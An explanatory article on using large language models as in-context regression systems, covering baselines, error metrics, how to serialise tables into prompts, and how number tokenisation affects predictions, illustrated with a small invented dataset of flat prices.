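# Large language models as in-context regression systems: from numbers in a prompt to numeric predictions

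## What it means to use a language model for regression

Regression means predicting a numeric quantity from other known quantities, such as the price of a house from its size and location, or the strength of a concrete beam from its dimensions. Banks, engineers and scientists usually do this with statistical software that fits a formula, or a more flexible model, to past cases. In the early 2020s, researchers began writing the past cases out as text, giving them to a general-purpose large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) and asking for the number for a new case. The model writes out a number, which is often a reasonable estimate.

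The known quantities are called features, and the number to predict is called the target. The running example is a small invented dataset in which each row is a flat, with floor area and age as features and price, in thousands of euros, as the target.

| Flat | Floor area (m²) | Age (years) | Price (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 210 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 350 |
| 3 | 65 | 20 | 280 |
| 4 | 100 | 5 | 435 |
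| 5 | 40 | 45 | 155 |
| New | 70 | 15 | ? |

Each price is exactly 40, plus 4 for every square metre, minus 1 for every year of age, so the right answer for the new flat is 305. Real prices are less regular, but a known answer makes it easy to see what each method does.

### From predicting text to predicting a number

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, its developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting how text continues. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete.

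A language model writes a number the same way it writes words, one token at a time, without running a regression routine. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) gives the example of 0.1875, which OpenAI's GPT-4o has to write in four steps: "0", ".", "187" and "5".

The loop is useful for prediction because of in-context learning, the ability of a model to learn a task from examples in its prompt (the text that the user supplies). Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with translation in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model continues with "dog", although nobody told it to translate or changed its weights. In-context regression replaces the word pairs with rows of data. The prompt lists the five flats with their prices, then the new flat with the price left blank.

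Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, the first large test of the method, state the problem in a form that fits any regression technique. There are n input-output pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and a new input x. Each x is a list of feature values, each y is a single number, and some unknown function f connects them, so that y = f(x). The task is to return ŷ, an estimate of the y that belongs to the new x. For the flats, n is 5 and each x holds two values. The language model's way of producing ŷ has three parts:

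ŷ = number( M( text(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x) ) )

Here "text" is the serialisation, the rule that turns rows into a prompt; M is the language model; and "number" is the procedure that reads the digits from the reply. M has the same weights whether the prompt is about flats, cars or beams, so the five flats can affect the answer only by being in the prompt. Linear regression instead computes a few coefficients from the five flats and then no longer needs the flats to make predictions.

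*Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) defines each x as a set of pairs, each made up of a feature name and its value. One of the paper's used cars, for example, has a fuel economy of 16, a mileage of 0 and a price of 95,595. The prompt includes the names, which ordinary statistical methods don't use, along with the numbers. n can be zero, in which case the model has only the names and values of the new row to predict from.

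### Four neighbouring methods

Several other techniques involve similar networks or similar data, and results for one of them say little about the rest.

Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer (the network design that language models use) from scratch on numeric functions, rather than testing a language model. The network had 9.5 million weights and saw no text. At each training step they drew new random functions, such as linear functions of 20 inputs, and trained the network to predict each function's next value from the values before it. The inputs went in as vectors and the prediction came out as a plain number. After about 32 million such functions, the weights stayed fixed, and the network could estimate a new function from examples. With 40 examples, its squared error divided by the number of inputs was 0.0006. It could not have achieved this by recalling a function from training,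 because the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2. So a transformer can carry out something very close to linear regression in a single pass. One trained on web pages and books may not do so, because, as *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) points out, the usual training loss over tokens does not directly encode numerical distance.

Fine-tuning starts from a language model but then changes it. *LIFT* (Dinh, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) turned each row of a dataset into a sentence and continued the model's training on those sentences. The resulting model is specialised for one table, so fine-tuning must be repeated for each new table.

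Tabular foundation models are the closest alternative to in-context regression with a language model, since they also use examples to predict a value for a new row without any change to their weights. The best known is TabPFN. According to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), its developers trained it on a large collection of purely synthetic datasets. It works directly on tables and was not trained on text.

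The last confusion is the easiest to fall into because the user may not notice it. A chatbot that receives a spreadsheet may write a program, run it and report the output. OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT writes and runs Python code for some tasks. If that code calls a linear regression routine, then linear regression made the prediction and the language model only chose the tool. For many practical purposes, this works better. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that two recent models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, did far better on machine-learning tasks when they could execute code than when they could only generate text.

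Researchers who want to study the model itself therefore turn off its tools. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) call this set-up "pure inference mode". The model receives all the data in one message and gives one reply, without code, retrieval or fine-tuning. Their experiments test classification, but the same restrictions define in-context regression.

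### The standard methods used for comparison

An error figure means little without a baseline, a standard method that predicts the same targets. Five baselines recur in this literature.

- Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, with the smallest total squared error. On the five flats it recovers the rule and answers 305.
- Nearest neighbours averages the targets of the most similar examples. Flat 3 is closest to the new flat, so one neighbour gives 280; adding flat 2 gives 315.
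- A random forest averages many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions such as "is the area above 72 m²?". It cannot predict a price outside the range of its examples.
- Gradient boosting also uses trees, but builds them one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular implementations.
- A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs tend to have similar targets, and returns an estimate together with a measure of its uncertainty.

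Vacareanu and colleagues also included simple rules that ignore the features: always predict the mean of the example targets (286 for the flats), repeat the last target (155), or pick an earlier target at random. A language model that cannot beat these rules has gained nothing from the features.

Tuning and the amount of data can considerably change what a comparison between language models and baseline methods means. Most of the baselines have settings, such as the number of trees, and Vacareanu and colleagues left them all at the defaults of a standard software package. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tried 50 combinations of settings for the random forest and for XGBoost on every dataset, which makes those methods harder to beat and a win over them stronger evidence. They also gave the language models and the baselines the same examples. Liu and colleagues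 trained their baselines on 4,000 rows, while their prompts held 10, 20 or 500, so a performance gap in their study could reflect the amount of data as well as the quality of the method.

### Three ways to measure the error

Suppose that some method has predicted the prices of four further flats.

| True price | Predicted price | Size of error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 220 | 20 | 400 |
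| 260 | 250 | 10 | 100 |
| 340 | 330 | 10 | 100 |
| 400 | 440 | 40 | 1,600 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, here (20 + 10 + 10 + 40) / 4 = 20, or 20,000 euros. It is easy to interpret, but it is in the same unit as the target, so an MAE for flat prices cannot be compared with an MAE for blood pressure.

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) removes the unit by dividing the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the true values. For example, if the absolute errors sum to 80 and the true values sum to 1,200, the WAPE is 6.7%.

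R², the coefficient of determination, compares the method with a constant guess. Its formula is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

The squared errors add up to 2,200. The mean of the four true prices is 300, and their squared distances from it add up to 10,000 + 1,600 + 1,600 + 10,000 = 23,200. R² is therefore 1 − 2,200 / 23,200, or about 0.91. A perfect set of predictions scores 1. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the last flat accounts for half of the MAE but almost three quarters of the squared error.

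R² can fall below zero. A method that priced each of the four flats 100 too high would rank them correctly and get every difference between them right, but it would still score −0.72. A constant guess of 286, the mean of the five example flats, scores −0.03 because these four flats have a slightly different mean. Negative scores are also common in published results. In *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?*, Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) used records of 442 diabetes patients to predict the progress of the disease a year later. Linear regression reached an R² of 0.45. The three language models that returned results scored −0.17, −0.24 and −1.41, so a constant guess at the mean would have scored higher than any of them.

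### Why anyone would do this

With scores like those, it isn't obvious why someone would use a language model for regression when a laptop can fit a linear regression in well under a second.

One reason to use a language model for regression is convenience, since the user doesn't have to choose a model, write code or run any training. In *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025) had in mind home buyers who want a second opinion on an asking price but have neither a database nor the skill to use one. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ten sold properties and asked for the price of another. In King County, Washington, its predictions were off by 18.6% on average, compared with 21.1% for nearest neighbours using ten sales picked in the same way and 13.8% for LightGBM trained on nearly 13,000 sales. In Barcelona, the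 error was 18.4% for the language model and 15.6% for LightGBM. In Beijing, where prices had changed a lot over time, it was 41% for the language model and 11% for LightGBM.

This is slightly less convenient than it looks, though. Geerts and colleagues chose the ten examples by searching the full training data for five properties near the one in question and five with similar characteristics, which a home buyer without a database cannot do. Language models are also not the only models that skip the training step, since TabPFN does too.

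The case for using language models is stronger when data are scarce. In some sciences, each row requires a laboratory experiment or a field measurement, so even a hundred rows can be hard to collect. Ma and colleagues compared five language models with tuned baselines and TabPFN on 20 scientific datasets. With five examples, the median R² was 0.35 for the language models and −0.08 for the three best conventional methods; with a hundred examples, the two groups performed about equally well. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that direct prediction by language models is most useful in niches, such as small datasets or those with informative feature names.

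Unlike the usual baselines, a language model can use the column names. In the example of the five flats, the large ones are also the new ones. If the prices were noisy, as real prices are, five rows of bare numbers would hardly show whether buyers were paying for space or for newness. The names "floor area" and "age" do much to settle this for anyone who has read about housing, and a language model's training text contains a great deal about housing. Ma and colleagues describe this knowledge as a prior, a starting belief that the examples then correct. TabPFN also has a prior, but it comes from synthetic tables and is the same whether a column holds square metres or milligrams.

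## Writing a table as a prompt

A language model takes a single string of text as input, so using a table means converting it to text. This conversion, called serialisation, determines whether the words "floor area" appear, how the flats are separated, and how many digits each price has. Here are three ways to write the five flats.

The first uses the template of Vacareanu and colleagues, which labels each value by its position and leaves a blank line between examples.

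```
Predict the output for the last case. Reply with the number only.

Feature 1: 50
Feature 2: 30
Output: 210

Feature 1: 80
Feature 2: 10
Output: 350

Feature 1: 65
Feature 2: 20
Output: 280

Feature 1: 100
Feature 2: 5
Output: 435

Feature 1: 40
Feature 2: 45
Output: 155

Feature 1: 70
Feature 2: 15
Output:
```

The second drops the labels, like a spreadsheet saved as plain text.

```
Predict the output for the last case. Reply with the number only.

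50,30,210
80,10,350
65,20,280
100,5,435
40,45,155
70,15,
```

The third gives every value a name and a unit, much as Ma and colleagues do in their main template.

```
Predict the price of the last flat. Reply with the number only.

Floor area (m²): 50, Age (years): 30
Price (thousand euros): 210

Floor area (m²): 80, Age (years): 10
Price (thousand euros): 350

Floor area (m²): 65, Age (years): 20
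Price (thousand euros): 280

Floor area (m²): 100, Age (years): 5
Price (thousand euros): 435

Floor area (m²): 40, Age (years): 45
Price (thousand euros): 155

Floor area (m²): 70, Age (years): 15
Price (thousand euros):
```

The three prompts contain the same numbers but differ a lot in length. The approximate token counts below assume a tokeniser like GPT-4o's, which encodes a number of up to three digits as one token.

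| Form | Tokens per flat | Prompt with 5 flats | Prompt with 100 flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Feature 1: … Output: …" | 19 | 125 | 1,900 |
| Comma-separated rows | 6 | 50 | 600 |
| Names and units | 25 | 160 | 2,500 |

### The instruction

The instruction mainly has to stop the model from writing anything except the number. Vacareanu and colleagues noticed that some models gave an explanation before the answer, so they added a line asking for the number alone. Ma and colleagues used a longer template that opens by calling the model an expert in predicting the target, puts the task, the examples and the new row under separate headings, and forbids any explanation. Only ten of 603,120 replies lacked a readable number.

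More elaborate wording seems to improve predictions very little. Ma and colleagues tested two added instructions on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3 Flash. One asked the model to treat the feature names as informative, and the other also asked it to consider causal relationships between the features and the target. With five examples, the first raised the median R² by 0.014 and the second by less than 0.001.

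### Where to put the feature names

Feature names usually help when examples are few, but they don't have to appear next to every value. Ma and colleagues also tested a compact layout that defines each feature once, at the top, and refers to it by a code. A flat would become "x1=50; x2=30; y=210", which takes about 14 tokens instead of 25. Adding feature names improved the median R² by 0.305 in this layout and by 0.334 in the original one, so the models could evidently connect a code with a name given earlier.

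The same experiment gives a reason to leave categories as words. The compact layout replaced text values, such as "male" and "female", with codes like "v1_1". In the nine datasets that had text values, putting the words back raised R² by a median of 0.214.

### Separators between values and between rows

In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed tests of prompt layout for regression. They used three functions of a single input: an S-shaped curve (sigmoid) with 10 examples, a quadratic with 20, and a rising line with waves (linear plus cosine) with 75. They added a little random noise to the examples, took the median of 50 sampled answers as the prediction, and repeated each test with ten random choices of examples. The table gives the MAE of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023. Only rows within the same group are comparable.

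| Choice | Sigmoid | Quadratic | Linear + cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separators** | | | |
| Comma within pairs, nothing between them | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.119 |
| Comma within pairs, line break between them | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.079 |
| "x=…, y=…" and a line break | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| **Order of examples** | | | |
| Nearest to the new input last | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.080 |
| Random | 0.060 | 0.095 | 0.204 |
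| From smallest to largest input | 0.073 | 0.246 | 0.154 |
| **Range of the targets** | | | |
| 0 to 1 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.060 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.060 |

A prompt needs two separators, one between the values within an example and another between examples. Without the second, the error rose by a third to a half. With both present, the exact characters mattered much less, and the small advantage of "x=…, y=…" was mostly within the variation between runs. Requeima and colleagues chose a comma and a space between values and a line break between examples. They kept the space because some countries write decimals with a comma, so "3,5" could be read as one number or two.

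This finding has held up on newer models. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) collected results from 126 students who ran GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini on 18 datasets, eight of them regression problems. Some prompts listed each row as names and values ("age: 67, duration: 6"), and others described it in sentences. Ding divided the typical error by the spread of the targets, so always guessing the mean scores 1. Switching between the two formats changed this score by a median of 0.006 on the regression datasets. Adding five examples lowered it by 0.105, and using the larger model, GPT-4.1 mini, lowered it by 0.182.

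*Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) reports a similar result for classification. Across 32 datasets and models that included Qwen3 and GLM-4.7 Flash, the best of five formats (markdown or HTML, depending on the model) ranked only 1.0 to 1.5 places above the worst on average. More examples or a fuller task description had a larger effect than the choice of format.

### The order of rows and columns

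The order of the examples mattered far more than the punctuation. Requeima and colleagues got the best results by sorting the examples from least to most similar to the new case. Compared with random order, this order roughly halved Mixtral's error on the quadratic and cut it by about 60% on the wavy line.

For the new flat, with 70 m² and 15 years, the order would be flats 5, 4, 1, 2 and 3, if a square metre counts as much as a year. The prompt would then end with flat 3, which costs 280, while the new flat's true price is 305. Requeima and colleagues suggest that the order acts as a hint to give nearby examples more weight. But even a model that simply repeated the last price would do better with this order, answering 280 instead of the 155 it would give with the flats in their original order. So part of the gain may come from the sorting itself, which already identifies the nearest example,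 as a nearest-neighbour method would.

Requeima and colleagues' method had a smaller error than Vacareanu and colleagues' method in 78 of 100 trials, each with 50 examples and both using Llama-2-7B. Its average error was 0.836, against 3.137. Requeima and colleagues credit both the sorting and taking the median of many samples instead of a single answer, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

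The evidence on ordering still comes from Mixtral and two Llama-2 models. Ma and colleagues tested much newer models but always listed examples in their original row order, so their work doesn't show whether sorting still helps. Sorting also takes more work, because each new row needs its own prompt, and with several features someone has to choose a distance measure.

The target column must come last because the model writes from left to right and has to fill in the target after the features. Ma and colleagues kept the features in the order of the original dataset. Column order may affect a language model's predictions, although it makes no difference to linear regression.

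A table can also go into the prompt column by column, with all the floor areas first, then all the ages, then all the prices. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) compared this with writing row by row on a lookup task, where the model had to find a row by one value and return another value from it. Each table had 256 cells, and the three models were small (two Qwen models with 3 billion weights and Phi-3.5 Mini). Writing row by row gave the correct answer 42 to 54 percentage points more often when the table had 64 rows and 4 columns, but writing column by column was ahead by 35 to 59 points when it had 4 rows and 64 columns.

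The mistakes help to explain the reversal. In wide tables written row by row, the models often found the right row but returned a value from the wrong column, because the column names appeared only once, at the top. In tall tables written column by column, they tended to find the right column but the wrong row. Looking up a value is much simpler than regression, so the gaps may not be the same size in regression. Still, a table with many examples and few features is tall, which favours writing it row by row. Repeating the column names, as in the third prompt above, keeps each value next to its label but uses more tokens.

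### Units and rounding

A unit indicates what size of number to expect. For example, "Price: 210" looks wrong for a flat unless the prompt specifies thousands of euros. Ma and colleagues included units wherever a dataset recorded them. Their compact layout had units both with and without feature names, so the improvement they measured there comes from the names, not the units.

Rounding is mostly a way to save tokens. Vacareanu and colleagues rounded the inputs to two decimal places because of their budget and the limited prompt length of some models, and confirmed that the strong results remained without rounding. Ma and colleagues left the values as recorded in all their main experiments. It is sensible to keep the rounding step well below the error the model would make without rounding. For example, rounding the flat prices to the nearest ten thousand euros would blur the effect of age,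 which is only one thousand euros per year.

*TabGemma* (2025) writes every number in scientific notation with four significant digits, so 305 becomes 3.050 × 10². This gives very large and very small values the same format. But TabGemma is a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained further on tables in this notation, so its results can't show whether the notation would help an ordinary language model.

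### Whether to rescale the numbers

Researchers disagree about whether the numbers should keep their original scale. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues rescale them in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023). Their method, LLMTime, predicts the next values in a series, such as monthly sales, and prepares the series in three steps.

1. Divide all values by a constant, chosen so that a certain percentile of the series becomes 1.
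2. Keep a fixed number of decimal places and leave out the decimal point, which then carries no information.
3. For GPT-3, put spaces between the digits so that each digit becomes a separate token.

The first step divides the flat prices by 350, their 75th percentile, giving 0.60, 1.00, 0.80, 1.24 and 0.44. The second step turns these into 60, 100, 80, 124 and 44. If the model answered 87, the predicted price would be 0.87 × 350 = 304.5.

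The main reason to rescale is that very large numbers use many tokens. Gruver and colleagues don't divide by the maximum, so that a few examples have an extra digit to show the model that larger values are possible. As evidence, they report that LLMTime had clearly lower errors than PromptCast, an earlier method that puts the original numbers into an English question. But the two methods also differ in how they phrase the task and space the digits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from rescaling.

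Requeima and colleagues keep the original scale because they think it carries information. For example, 305,000 euros looks like the price of a flat, but a rescaled value of 87 could be anything. In their test, both methods used Llama-2-7B to forecast 36 days of London temperatures from the previous 50, and theirs had the lower error. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale either, because their prompts also included the day of each reading. Their lead grew as they removed more readings, which suggests that their method did better partly because it handled gaps better.

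Their own test of scale, in the last group of the table, partly supports the other side. When the prompt included no text about the problem, targets between 0 and 1 generally gave the lowest errors. Requeima and colleagues explain that a wider range requires the model to get more digits right, and sometimes a minus sign too. The effect was modest. Going from 0–1 to ±1,000 raised Mixtral's error by 28% on the sigmoid, 14% on the quadratic and 7% on the wavy line. Putting the examples in random order raised the error far more on the quadratic and the wavy line.

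Ma and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how much the original scale of the data helps the models. They multiplied each feature and the target by its own secret factor, either between 5 and 31.6 or the inverse of such a number. A 50 m² flat priced at 210,000 euros might become a 5 m² flat priced at 4.2 million. With five examples, names improved the median R² by 0.343 at the original scale but only by 0.234 after rescaling. The rescaled prompts without names used the same factors, so awkward digits alone can't explain the smaller improvement. At the original scale, the models had been using their knowledge of how large such quantities normally are.

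The two positions are therefore compatible. If the prompt names the variables, the original scale is better, because the model can compare the numbers with what it learned in training. Rescaling loses little when the numbers come without any description, and a range of about 0 to 1 may help slightly, although the evidence for this still comes from 2023 models.

### Missing values

Most standard methods need a number in every cell, so analysts often fill gaps with an average or a value estimated from neighbouring cells. A prompt can show the gap instead. Gruver and colleagues mark each missing value with "NaN", short for "not a number", as in "64, NaN, NaN, 49". With LLaMA-2 70B, this gave forecasts about as good as those of conventional methods that filled the gaps first.

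Requeima and colleagues, and later Ma and colleagues, omit missing values. This is safe when each value has a label, but comma-separated rows need a placeholder. Without one, a flat of unknown age would become "50,210", with 210 where the age should be.

*Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) cites Ono and Lee (2024) as finding that choosing which columns to include helped language models more consistently than rescaling the values or filling in missing ones.

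### How many rows to predict per call

The simplest approach is to ask for one new row at a time, as Ma and colleagues and Ding both do. Each prediction then depends only on the examples, and the examples can have a different order for each new row. But every call has to include all the examples again. Predicting 50 new flats from 100 examples in the named format would take about 127,000 input tokens, compared with fewer than 4,000 if all 50 were in one prompt. This is still cheap with small models. Ding's runs of 100 predictions cost a median of half a cent with GPT-4.1 nano and two cents with GPT-4.1 mini.

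When a model predicts several rows in sequence, its earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones. Requeima and colleagues tested this by adding each prediction to the prompt as another example. With the nearest examples last, Mixtral's MAE hardly changed (from 0.053 to 0.049 on the quadratic, for instance), but the model gave the true values higher probabilities. This method also made the predictions depend on the order of the new rows and take longer to generate. Llama-2-7B needed 170 seconds instead of 81 for 40 predictions from 10 examples.

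## How numbers are split into tokens

A program called a tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens before the model receives it. Its rules are fixed before training, and users can't change them. These rules determine how many tokens a price takes in the prompt, and how many tokens the model must generate one at a time to write a price in reply.

Most research on number tokenization concerns arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong. Small errors matter less in regression, so 304 is an excellent estimate of 305. The problems found in arithmetic might therefore also occur in regression, but the arithmetic results don't show that they do.

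### Single digits or groups of three

Most tokenisers are built by byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that this method splits numbers haphazardly. In GPT-3's vocabulary, a number such as 710 could have its own token while 711 did not. This is why Gruver and colleagues put spaces between the digits for GPT-3.

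Developers have since added explicit rules for digits. *MoMaTune* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two conventions. Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V2 and the Qwen models from 2.5 to 3.5 give every digit its own token. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and phi-4 use tokens of up to three digits.

GPT-4o's tokeniser follows the second convention. According to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), it first cuts text into chunks, such as runs of letters, runs of punctuation and runs of one to three digits, and never merges anything across a cut. It therefore splits 0.1875 into "0", ".", "187" and "5", because the decimal point forms its own chunk and the four digits after it exceed the three-digit limit.

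| Number as written | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 305 | 305 | 3 · 0 · 5 |
| 304.5 | 304 · . · 5 | 3 · 0 · 4 · . · 5 |
| 0.1875 | 0 · . · 187 · 5 | 0 · . · 1 · 8 · 7 · 5 |
| 305000 | 305 · 000 | 3 · 0 · 5 · 0 · 0 · 0 |
| 1250000 | 125 · 000 · 0 | 1 · 2 · 5 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 0 |

The right price for the new flat is 305 thousand euros. GPT-4o generates "305" as a single token, chosen from about a thousand possible numbers, while Qwen generates it one digit at a time, choosing from ten digits at each step. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) describes a number written digit by digit as a path through a tree that branches at every digit. If all prices have three digits, the first branch narrows the price to a range of a hundred thousand euros.

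Grouping also saves tokens. The row "50,30,210" with its line break takes six tokens in GPT-4o, but would take ten if each digit were a separate token. Three digits is only the upper limit for a group, and some tokenisers lack tokens for certain groups. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of a tokeniser that first splits 12345 into "123" and "45", then splits "123" into "1" and "23" because it has no token for 123.

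### Order and distance

The model receives each token as an identification number (ID) that is unrelated to the token's numeric value. In an example from *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025), −32.7914 becomes the five tokens "-", "32", ".", "791" and "4", with the IDs 12, 843, 13, 26234 and 19. These IDs don't indicate that 791 is more than 32, so the model has to learn that from text.

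The usual training loss does not directly measure how far a wrong number is from the correct one. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the correct price is 200 and a model with three-digit tokens gives "200" a probability of one half. If the other half goes to "199", the average squared error of its sampled answers would be 0.5. If it goes to "900", half of the answers would be wrong by 700, and the average squared error would be 245,000. The token loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, in both cases.

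Single-digit tokens don't solve this problem, because numbers that are close in value can still differ in more tokens than numbers that are far apart. The number 200 differs from 199 in all three digits but from 900 only in the first. Lyu and colleagues give a similar example with 0.4271. Raising its first decimal digit by one changes the value by 23.4%, and raising its fourth by one changes it by 0.0234%, but each edit changes just one token.

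A model can still learn order and distance with this loss, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each number occurs in a given context. Prices of similar flats cluster together, so a model that matches these frequencies has to give neighbouring prices similar probabilities. But it must learn this from many examples, while squared error has distance built in.

Models do learn some numerical structure this way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested the vectors that GPT-2 stores for whole numbers below 1,000. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from a number's vector whether the number was even and what its last digit was, but it did no better than chance at finding the remainder after division by 3 or 7. The last digit is of limited use in regression, because numbers as far apart as 199 and 909 share it.

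Lyu and colleagues tested whether seven language models are sensitive to the size of numbers. They edited either the first or the fourth digit of a number in a record of particle-physics measurements, then compared how far the model's internal representation of the record moved. Editing the first digit changed the value a thousand times as much as editing the fourth, but moved the representation only 1.1 to 2.1 times as far. Models with single-digit and three-digit tokens had similar ratios. These ratios suggest that the models barely distinguish important digits from unimportant ones, although good predictions don't require a ratio of 1,000.

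In a more encouraging test from the same study, Lyu and colleagues used thousands of labelled records to fit a linear model to Qwen3-14B's internal representations. The linear model predicted the energy content of foods with an R² of 0.95 and the critical temperature of superconductors with an R² of 0.81. The representations therefore contain considerable information about size. But the linear model made these predictions, so the test doesn't show how well Qwen3-14B could use that information in its own answers.

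### Place values that do not line up

Groups of three create a further problem when the tokeniser groups digits from the left. People group them from the right, as in 8,302,080, so that each group stands for millions, thousands or units. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokenisers start from the left, so what a group stands for depends on the length of the number. Singh and Strouse illustrate this with an addition.

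| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

On the left, 830 and 352 count tens of thousands, but 118 counts hundreds of thousands. On the right, every column lines up.

Singh and Strouse made the tokenizer group digits from the right by writing the numbers with commas. On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, but separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help. The errors without commas were very regular. When the sum had more digits than either of the numbers added, GPT-3.5 was right only 8% of the time, and in nearly all of its failures it got the first three digits right and the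 fourth wrong.

These were models from 2023, and the problem has since become much smaller for addition. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models and found that even those using little or no written reasoning were excellent at addition. Some developers have also changed how their tokenisers group digits. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokeniser that groups digits from the right, turning 1234567 into "1", "234" and "567", and cites Singh and Strouse as the reason.

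The same misalignment can arise in a regression prompt. A flat for 95000 euros becomes "950" and "00", while one for 435000 becomes "435" and "000", so the cheaper flat has the larger first token. With decimals, 0.25 contains the token "25" and 0.1875 contains "187", although 0.25 is the larger number. Consistent formatting avoids both problems, since prices in thousands fit into one token each, and 0.25 padded to 0.2500 splits in the same places as 0.1875. These precautions are easy, but Singh and Strouse tested only addition, so it isn't clear how much they would improve a regression.

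### Reading numbers and writing numbers

A model normally uses the same tokeniser to read and to write, which makes it hard to tell whether the input or the output tokens cause a difference in performance. To separate the two, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small four-layer transformers from scratch to add three-digit numbers, such as 347 + 231 = 578. The networks had the same training data and differed only in whether each number was one token or three, which the researchers varied separately for the numbers being added and for the answer.

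| Numbers being added | Answer | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Digit by digit | Digit by digit | 100% |
| One token each | Digit by digit | 98.6% |
| Digit by digit | One token | 98.9% |
| One token each | One token | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on how the model writes the answer. The training curves, which cover ten runs per design, are better evidence for this than the scores. Networks that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, however they read the input, while networks that wrote it as one token learned less reliably. The scores alone don't show that writing matters most, because the two mixed designs score almost the same. The scores are also averages over only the five most accurate saved versions of each design, which hides failed training runs.

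The explanation is the feedback the network gets during training. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right whether the answer is one token or three. But a network that writes 578 as three tokens gets a separate error signal for each digit, while one that writes it as a single token gets only one signal, which doesn't indicate which digit was wrong.

Baeumel and colleagues also examined what the networks had computed by the equals sign, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. In this experiment, all numbers were written backwards, units first, so that the network never needed a later digit to work out the current one. In networks that output one digit at a time, the probes could recover only the first digit of the answer, and their accuracy on the other two stayed near chance. In networks that output the answer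 as a single token, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. Again, how the input was tokenized made little difference.

When digits are in the normal order, the first digit can depend on a carry from later ones. In this case, networks that wrote one digit at a time partly computed later digits in advance. Probe accuracy for the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 when the input was also split into digits, and from 0.12 to 0.69 when it was not.

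Pretrained language models show a similar pattern. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, probed three of them just before they wrote the first digit of a sum. In Llama 3, which writes three digits at once, the probes found all three digits. In Mistral and Gemma, which write one digit at a time, the probes found the first digit, some information about the second and very little about the third. This leads to errors in sums like 147 + 255, where the first digit depends on a carry that starts in the last column. A model that misses the carry begins with 3 instead of 4 and is wrong by about 100.

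In regression, a single-digit model faces a similar difficulty near round numbers. If the flat's price is close to 300, the model has to choose between 2 and 3 before it has written the later digits that would determine which is right. A wrong first digit can cause a large error, although the model can still reduce it by following a 2 with "99". The experiments on addition don't show how often this happens in regression.

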